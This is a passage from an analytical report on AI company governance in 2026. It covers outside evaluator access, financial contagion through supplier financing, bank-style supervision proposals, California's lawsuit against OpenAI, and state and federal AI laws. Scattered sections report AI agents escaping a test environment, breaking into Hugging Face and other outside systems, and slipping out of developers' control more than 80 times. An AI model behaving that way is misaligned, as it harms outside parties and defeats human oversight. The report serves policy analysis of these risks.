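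Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman made the same promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues report no such commitment from Elon Musk or Demis Hassabis, who had also endorsed the idea of slowing down.

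The chief executives' claim that none of them can slow down alone needs qualification, because OpenAI had paused frontier training by itself the month before. But a single company can't easily stay slow while its rivals catch up, and Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, not a few weeks. He presented coordination as a way to get that time without giving up a commercial advantage. So the obstacle is mainly the loss of that advantage, which a company could choose to accept.

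In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes how employees can spread good practice without a revolt. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the policy. This is plausible in a field with so few experts, but the evidence is his own recollection. The mechanism would also work only for policies that recruits can see and care about.

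### Whether the companies kept their word

Anthropic began to carry out its promise after about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees got equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

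The arrangement soon produced a public report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment, though they at least know that evidence is missing because METR had the right to say when its findings depended on removed material.

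OpenAI took about nine weeks to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it did on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise of employee-level access. Each assessor gets the material that OpenAI thinks its task requires. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

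Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence protects OpenAI from rumours, but an outsider is most likely to learn about unrecorded problems from staff.

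OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said they fulfilled an accord between companies and the White House. It did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably a retreat, but hopes he is wrong.

Even with full access, the evaluators would have no power to stop anything. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that those supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product. Anthropic has said that its evaluators should not depend on it financially, which would give them part of the financial independence that bank supervisors have.

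Nobody can yet say whether the companies have slowed down, because their September promises did not specify a speed. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its successive models predict text, which is one possible measure of progress, and Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. Such a measure could help check whether the companies are keeping to a limit, but they would first have to agree on one.

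### The episodes compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about which aim each outcome served. It does not measure how much safer anyone became.

| Episode | Who pressed, and how | How long it took | What changed | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Former employees, through the press | About a week | OpenAI dropped most non-disparagement terms | Safety, indirectly |
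| Departures of OpenAI's safety leaders, 2024 | Two senior researchers, by resigning | Two weeks to a new committee | OpenAI created the committee but dissolved their team | Unclear |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Attorneys general and campaigners on one side, investors on the other | About ten months | The nonprofit kept control, and investors got ordinary stock | Both safety and revenue |
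| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | The US government, by withdrawing business | Still in dispute in late 2026 | Anthropic refused to drop its limits and lost business | Safety |
| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Publicity, with regulators following | Eight weeks to disclosure, under three more to the first pause | OpenAI paused some work and promised closer monitoring | Safety |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers, by objecting internally | Unknown | OpenAI held the model back | Safety |
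| Promises on outside evaluators, 2026 | Unclear: the incident, a resignation and a rival's example | Five weeks at Anthropic, nine at OpenAI | Evaluators got access but no power to stop anything | Safety, modestly |

Safety did better in these seven episodes than one would expect from a profit motive alone. There are no reports of investors publicly demanding more caution in any of them, so investors deserve little of the visible credit. Current and former employees did more, mostly by supplying information or advice. None of their successes after 2023 depended on a mass threat to quit.

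Seven episodes at two companies are too few to show how often pressure works, and they are not independent, since the Hugging Face incident contributed to at least two of the later ones. Several pressures also acted at once, so it is impossible to know, for instance, whether OpenAI would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra if attorneys general had not already been demanding documents. Meta, SpaceX and Google barely appear in the table, which may mean that their staff and investors applied less pressure, or that less of what happened there became public.

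The table leaves out disputes that stayed private, so employees may be more or less effective than it suggests. There is no public record when a manager drops a risky plan after two engineers object, or when a manager quietly overrules them. The record is especially thin for OpenAI's earlier years, because until May 2024 its exit terms gave people who had witnessed such disputes a strong reason to keep silent.

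## Whether one company's failure would spread to others

No failure at one frontier AI company has yet brought down another, and the disputes since 2023 have mostly affected the companies where they began. But these companies now owe enormous sums to suppliers they share, so a failure today might spread further.

One company's failure could spread to others through financial ties, the loss of a service, or the people and knowledge that a collapsing company releases. Several companies could also fail together under the same pressure. The result might be a financial crisis, in which loans go bad and people lose savings and jobs, or a safety catastrophe, in which an AI model does grave harm. Economists have mostly studied the financial danger, which is separate from the safety danger because a company can go bankrupt without having built anything dangerous.

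### Suppliers that are also lenders and owners

An AI developer has to order chips and data centres long before it earns the revenue to pay for them. Suppliers want the orders, so some help with the financing. If a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's stock and the developer spends the money on the maker's chips, the chip maker has in effect paid for the stock with chips. If the developer later fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a large customer.

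*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) traces several such arrangements through Anthropic's listing documents. The table also includes Zinner's later figures from the final prospectus and the value of Broadcom's leases, which comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic buys or rents | Further financing on offer | Stock in Anthropic |
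|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion of computing by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, as new computing capacity comes into use | 14.6% |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion of computing by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, on conditions | 13.4% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion of computing by May 2033 | None reported | A stake of unreported size |
| Broadcom | Equipment leases worth $161.2 billion | A credit line for the rent | About $1 billion bought at the listing |
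| AMD | Chips | Up to $2.5 billion, as it delivers chips | $2.5 billion bought at the listing |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

Broadcom shows how one company's trouble could spread to another. Investment firms set up separate companies that borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts this debt at $71 billion and reports that, for about $30 billion of it, Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' resale value. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could lose a customer, its stock could fall, and it might also have to compensate the lenders.

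The International Monetary Fund found the same pattern across the industry when it reviewed 14 deals made since 2023 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). Investors, mostly large cloud companies, put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into financially weaker AI firms, and were promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the promised revenue disappears.

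The largest suppliers could probably absorb such a loss. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offer price, based on roughly 17 billion shares. Losing it would hurt, but Amazon has other large businesses. Companies that borrow heavily to serve AI customers are more exposed. Oracle, for example, borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026, while its operations produced $32 billion in cash (Zinner, 2026, *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?*). It still had to deliver $638 billion of signed contracts, and large AI deals accounted for much of the recent growth in that total. Some customers had prepaid or supplied their own hardware, which reduces Oracle's risk.

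A weakened supplier could then harm another developer. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Oracle has also invested in Cohere, a smaller developer, and provides its computing power. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle might be less able and less willing to support Cohere. But Oracle would also have idle data centres to rent out, perhaps cheaply, which could benefit the surviving developers.

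### How long Anthropic could keep paying

The estimate that the $117 billion from Anthropic's share sales would last about 20 months without other income is slightly too high, because it assumes that the bills stay at $70.7 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, which leaves about $829 billion after the first year, or about $98 billion a year if spread evenly until the Amazon contract ends in April 2036. On that schedule, the proceeds would run out after about 18 months. With the $131 billion that Anthropic had before the listing, the money would last nearly three years. Neither figure includes salaries or other costs outside these contracts.

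It is extreme to assume no income at all for a company that took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments are also less rigid than their total suggests. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of them either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or came with a right to cancel. Anthropic is therefore in no immediate danger of running out of money. A long fall in revenue would be more dangerous, because most of its bills would stay the same.

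If Anthropic had to cut spending, its easiest saving would be to cancel the computing power it rents from SpaceX, which owns a rival frontier developer, SpaceXAI. The contract will be worth about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, and after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed that one customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue within months. SpaceXAI might then have less money behind it but more computing power, because SpaceX could use the chips itself.

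### Is OpenAI too big to fail?

In late 2025 the worry centred on OpenAI, which had promised to spend more than $1 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, who predicted that in an OpenAI crisis "this whole interlocking structure just freezes solid". Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who leads economic research at the investment firm PGIM, said Microsoft and Meta were buying chips for fear of being left behind. If OpenAI stumbled, he argued, that fear would vanish, and perhaps half of the investment then lifting American growth would stop. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in demand would leave lenders with collateral worth less than when they made the loans.

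Singh first assumes that rivals buy chips mainly because of OpenAI. That was more plausible in 2025 than it is now that Anthropic earns billions of dollars a month from its own customers. The later steps in the argument, from falling chip prices to bad loans, do not depend on which company fails.

OpenAI's finance chief caused an uproar with remarks that many people took as a request for a government guarantee. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI should not be rescued. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, adding that other companies would serve its customers and the economy would be fine. His point about customers is reasonable, but he doesn't address the lenders and suppliers in Singh's chain.

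Singh also denied that OpenAI was too big to fail, because the phrase implies that a government would step in to prevent the damage, and he doubted that it would. A company's failure could therefore harm the economy even if the company is not too big to fail in his sense.

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week in November 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that prices partly recovered and that the Bank of England saw only limited effects in other markets. This is good evidence that AI shares can fall a long way without a wider crisis, but weaker evidence about the failure of a developer, which could leave rent and loans unpaid in a way that a fall in share prices does not.

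The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to reach others. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro-area banks are not materially exposed to a fall in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. It adds that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to gauge. When a cloud company invests in an AI company that then pays it for computing, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that business would continue without the investment.

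The failure of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably seriously damage suppliers and lenders, and might cause a recession. The effect on safety is harder to predict. A crash would make money for training scarce, which could slow the development of dangerous models, but companies struggling to survive might also cut safety work that brings in no revenue.

Supplier financing may affect safety even without a crash. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that ordinary investors press a young company to spend less on computing, whereas an investor that also supplies the computing profits when the company spends more. Such an investor has little reason to welcome a pause in training. But Amazon's and Google's shares carry almost no votes at Anthropic. In a later account, Zinner also cautions that their contractual rights do not prove that they have used those rights to apply pressure.

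### Whether customers could switch

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has begun to offer discounts to customers who commit to several years, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work left to deliver, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

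If an AI company failed, its customers would also have alternatives. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a model it sells, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026) notes in *Patience on AI* that the open model can run on two desktop computers. A business with its own copy would keep the model even if Meta collapsed. He also points out that Meta has no cloud business or sales force for large companies, so replacing a service takes more than a comparable model.

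Switching to another developer can be hard even when a customer's contract allows it. A bank that has built fraud checks around one model must test the replacement before relying on it, and thousands of businesses might be doing this in the same week. Rivals would need enough computing power to serve them all. The failed developer's data centres would still exist, since cloud companies own most of them, but engineers might need time to get other models running well on the same chips.

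Sharing a few suppliers makes this worse. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports research showing that banks and asset managers can face a common risk even when they use the same AI for different tasks. One bank might use a model for credit scores and another might use it to manage portfolios, and both would lose it at the same time if its provider failed. Switching developers may not remove the dependence. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* lists a $10 billion contract under which Google provides cloud services to Meta, so a customer who left Google for Meta could still rely partly on Google's data centres.

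On this evidence, losing one developer would probably mean days or weeks of disruption for most customers. It could be much worse for a hospital or payments company with no alternative ready. The disruption could do real harm, but that harm would come from losing access to a model rather than from how the model behaves or is used. Publishing a model's weights reduces the risk of losing access but increases the risk of misuse, because the model remains available to everyone, including people who want to remove its safeguards.

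### Where the staff would go

Anthropic came out of a split at OpenAI in 2021. Sacra, which studies private companies, reports that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls being slow to take the company seriously as a business because it looked like a more cautious, less commercial version of OpenAI.

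Among others who left OpenAI, Elon Musk started xAI and Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Departures from OpenAI therefore produced both a company with an independent trust and one in which a single man has the final say.

These splits also produced more competitors. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a split can raise the danger even when the people who leave are careful, because the old company continues without them and faces more competitive pressure from the new one. Anthropic's supporters would answer that its safety research and example have made rivals more careful. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

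Unlike these founders, employees of a collapsing company could not choose when to leave or what to build. Most would need work within weeks, and the companies able to hire hundreds of them at once are those with the most money and computing power. Microsoft's offer in 2023 would have kept much of OpenAI's staff together under a different board. A less orderly collapse could separate the people who trained a model from those who knew its flaws. A buyer might then run the model without knowing about flaws that its makers had never written down.

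### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, an AI companion service with millions of users, failed in 2026, and the damage stayed contained. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million that still needed court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running.

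No other AI company appears to have suffered from Character.AI's bankruptcy, which supports Altman's view that a failed company can disappear while the industry carries on. But the bankruptcy is poor evidence about a frontier developer, mainly because of the difference in scale. Anthropic owes more than $32 million about every four hours, averaged over the year after September 2026. Character.AI's users could also find other chatbots, and there is no sign that banks or hospitals depended on it.

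Selling a bankrupt company's assets to pay its creditors can put sensitive material in a buyer's hands, a problem that would be much more serious at a frontier company. Character.AI's assets included records of intimate conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot (2026). The company then said it would transfer adult users' data to the buyer, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

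If a frontier developer failed, its most valuable assets would include the weights of its models, perhaps even those it had judged too dangerous to release. Creditors would want the highest price for them, and the highest bidder might not be the most careful. A financial failure could therefore cause a safety failure, even at a company that had handled its models well. Officials would probably intervene in the sale of a model that could carry out cyberattacks, but they would have to act quickly, while the staff who guarded it were leaving.

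The bankruptcy was also contained only financially. The deaths that led to the lawsuits happened before it, while the company was in business and investors were willing to fund it.

### When every company faces the same pressure

Competition can weaken safeguards at several companies without any of them failing. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its commitments to pause and replaced them with published plans and risk reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Mowshowitz found a related pressure in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warns that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. If Anthropic is right, its rivals must also choose between automating that work and losing, and a cautious board at any one of them cannot avoid that choice.

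This can happen without the companies copying one another. In Kaufman and Scott's terms, they resemble banks with the same exposure more than banks that have lent to each other. The security failures of 2026 fit this description. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have very different boards and owners, but each found that its models had broken into outside systems. Similar training methods and similar haste are a more likely explanation than contagion between companies.

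Pressure can also push companies towards caution, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in, so competition does not always make companies loosen their safeguards. It does put companies that show restraint at a disadvantage, and the clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came soon after a public failure, when carelessness had become a disadvantage too.

A shortage of money would be another shock that affects several developers at once. Patience reported that rising interest rates had already put pressure on CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows heavily to rent out AI chips. Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He competes with some of those companies, and Cape Fear Advisors treat his claim as a possibility. If he is right, the data centres that several developers have ordered could arrive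 late or never. Like other financial shocks, this one might slow the most dangerous work.

### A proposal to supervise AI companies as banks are supervised

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a government coordinator that could see weaknesses shared by rival companies, which no single company's board can see. Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound, and they missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same gap. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, because those are often the most capable and the least regulated.

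Companies, testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to the coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with plans prepared in advance. The coordinator would also look for patterns, so that it could warn other companies if the same trick defeated safeguards at two companies within a short period. It would track links between companies, including shared cloud providers, shared training data and staff who move from one to another.

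Banks must hold more capital when they take more risk. Under Mehta's scheme, riskier models would need more testing, tighter isolation, slower deployment or more independent audits. Three scores would determine how much:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester is less independent or has less access.
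- **The Alignment Robustness Score** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The second score increases with a tester's access to the model as well as their independence. Mehta suggests, as placeholders, a weight of 1.0 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. A fully independent tester who spends 1,000 hours asking questions would therefore add 200 to the score. In the same time, company staff with full access and an independence weight of 0.3, a figure chosen here for illustration, would add 300, and a fully independent tester with full access would add 1,000.

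OpenAI's break-ins exposed a weakness in the first score. A model confined to a test environment scores low because it has little reach, but OpenAI's agents did their damage after escaping from such an environment. Mehta anticipates part of the problem by setting a minimum reach for the most capable models. But if that minimum were 0.05, a confined, fully autonomous model trained with 100 units of computing power would score 5, while a widely used chatbot trained with half the computing power and an autonomy of 0.4 would score 20. The model more likely to break out would be subject to weaker precautions, unless its other scores were bad.

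Autonomy is also measured relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every company made its models more autonomous at the same rate, this part of the score would not change, even though the scheme is meant to catch risks that grow across the industry at once. Mehta adds other triggers, such as a model passing a preset threshold for a dangerous ability, which might catch what the score misses.

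Companies whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the industry would face stricter rules, as the largest banks do. They would also need plans for safely shutting down dangerous models. If regulators required it, these plans could settle in advance who may hold a bankrupt developer's weights. Requirements would tighten when AI abilities advanced quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed, which could reduce the incentive to race.

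The paper proposes this design but contains no experiments, and nobody has shown that the scores predict harm or that companies could not manipulate them. Mehta proposes rehearsals, such as a simulated theft by an insider, to measure how quickly the system would respond. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, because the American agencies chosen to run it have no power to demand reports.

Mehta also lists ways in which the comparison with banking fails. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no comparable accounts exist for what a model can do. AI can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time for judgement. A central bank can stop a panic by lending to solvent banks, but no institution can do the equivalent once a dangerous model has spread. This last difference matters most for safety, because if an AI company's collapse threatened the financial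 system, central banks could still use their ordinary tools to support the banks and markets it had damaged.

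## Whether regulators and courts can supply the missing check

A weak board matters less if regulators or courts can make the company change its conduct before harm occurs. In late 2026, American officials could investigate, sue and fine an AI company and demand reports from it, but few of their legal powers let them block its actions in advance.

### California's hold over OpenAI

California can use its authority over charities to oversee OpenAI, but not Meta or Anthropic, which no charity controls. It used that authority to obtain the 2025 memorandum, which keeps the Foundation in charge and lets its safety committee halt releases. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the resulting concessions ensured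 that "safety will be prioritized".

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office gives the Attorney General the most warning about changes to OpenAI's structure. The OpenAI Foundation must notify him at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's special shares or a move out of California. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But he has no veto, so if he objected, he would have to persuade a San Francisco court, which settles disputes under the memorandum.

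The memorandum requires no such notice before OpenAI tests or releases a model. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, so officials might first hear of a dangerous test long after it ended. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a broken promise. California's strongest threat may be to reopen the deal, because Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations, urged him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. By July Bonta's office had confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy.

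The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* criticises OpenAI's business dealings as well as its overlapping boards. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own stock. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't forbid such deals, so whether the contract broke the rules depends on who approved it and on what terms.

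Two of the campaigners' charges go further than the memorandum supports. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the staff, research and models it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide if the two disagree. The campaigners write that it requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but it sets no minimum, so a committee that asks for very little would not breach it. They also object that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement. But the memorandum preserves the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and new wording elsewhere would not by itself breach the deal. Both complaints are stronger as criticisms of the terms California accepted than as claims of a breach.

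### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He also named the Foundation as a defendant, although a year earlier he had accepted its control of the company as a safeguard.

The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could cover the testing of unreleased models, which a power to block releases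 doesn't cover.

OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If so, investigators can use a subpoena to force a company to respond and still not get useful information quickly.

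OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta did find that their own models had broken into outside systems, which supports his point about the industry, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings.

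Bonta sued about 17 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and nearly six months after its staff first noticed unauthorised traffic. That is quick for a lawsuit but slow relative to the pace of AI development. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, slightly less than 17 weeks. A court must still decide whether to order anything, and any order would bind only OpenAI.

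The law allows a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted a million misled customers, it would be $5 billion.

### What securities law can reveal

Securities law applies to any company that sells shares to the public, whether or not a charity controls it. Regulators can delay a listing if the company's disclosures are inadequate. Bracy and Orson Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully explains how its governance could affect investors. They also complain that the SEC has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies listing at higher valuations.

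Disclosure can show the public who holds power, as the publication of Anthropic's trust agreement did, and a company that lies about its safeguards in its disclosures can be sued. But disclosure rules are designed to protect investors, so a company might have to warn them that a safety committee could block its next product without having to give that committee any staff. Listed companies must report certain major events within four business days, but that deadline helps little when a company takes two months to understand what happened.

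### State laws for frontier developers

Three states have passed laws aimed at these companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for such reports when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

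The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Holding a company to its own framework also works only if the framework commits it to something. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often left major decisions, including whether to pause development, to the company's discretion. Some companies have revised their frameworks since then, but companies still have an incentive to keep their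 promises vague, because firm ones expose them to more fines.

The reporting deadlines would probably not have led OpenAI to warn officials before the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, because the staff who examined the security alert of 27 June decided that the test could continue. If they had treated the alert as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, before the attack. The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that, after the break-in, OpenAI itself urged California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53.

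### What Europe asks of a board

The EU's rules deal more directly with the board. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, whose eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk as the Act defines it. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company must document who is responsible for assessing whether its risk management works. It must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The company can choose who does the assessment and how.

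This addresses a weakness that OpenAI's directors complained of in 2023, when they depended on the chief executive for most of their information. It would help less at a company whose founder can replace any director who acts on a worrying report.

### The bills in Congress

Federal officials can already apply general consumer law to AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. Congress has not yet passed a law for frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

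*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
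| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for certain harms to outsiders |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a big change from June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, to suspend state rules for three years. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, also sought uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

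Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Companies are also trying to shape the legislation, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

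In the meantime, the White House has acted without a new law. Its SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A president can start or end such an informal arrangement quickly.

### An auditor who reports to the board

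Reformers also want to change how the companies themselves make decisions. An internal auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers responsible for those controls. This role is standard at listed companies and banks, but seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

An auditor would have been most useful at OpenAI in 2023. Mira Murati later testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review, and an auditor could have examined the records to establish whether he had. The directors would then have had a documented finding to show Microsoft and the employees, who wanted to know why they had fired him. They might still have had to reverse their decision, because some people who already distrusted Altman demanded his return for fear that the company would collapse.

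It is less clear that an auditor would have prevented the break-ins of 2026. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. A systems audit tests access controls, monitoring and incident response, all of which failed at OpenAI. But if major models come out every 110 days, about three would be released between yearly audits. Continuous auditing would keep up better but would create more work for development and safety teams. Giving auditors more technical detail can also improve the assurance they provide, but it increases the number of people who could leak that detail.

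### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision have a named owner. Before acting, that person would record the evidence, any objections, and whether the decision could still be stopped and undone. The public would see a summary that withheld the objectors' names. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge whether the owner had disclosed the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly, since that would teach people to avoid any decision that could go wrong.

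This rule could have applied to OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue, but only because the proposal covers decisions to class an incident as minor. The decision's owner would have had to write down why continuing was safe. The owner might then have looked for earlier incidents and realised that the problem from May had not gone away, or might have made the same mistake and documented it carefully.

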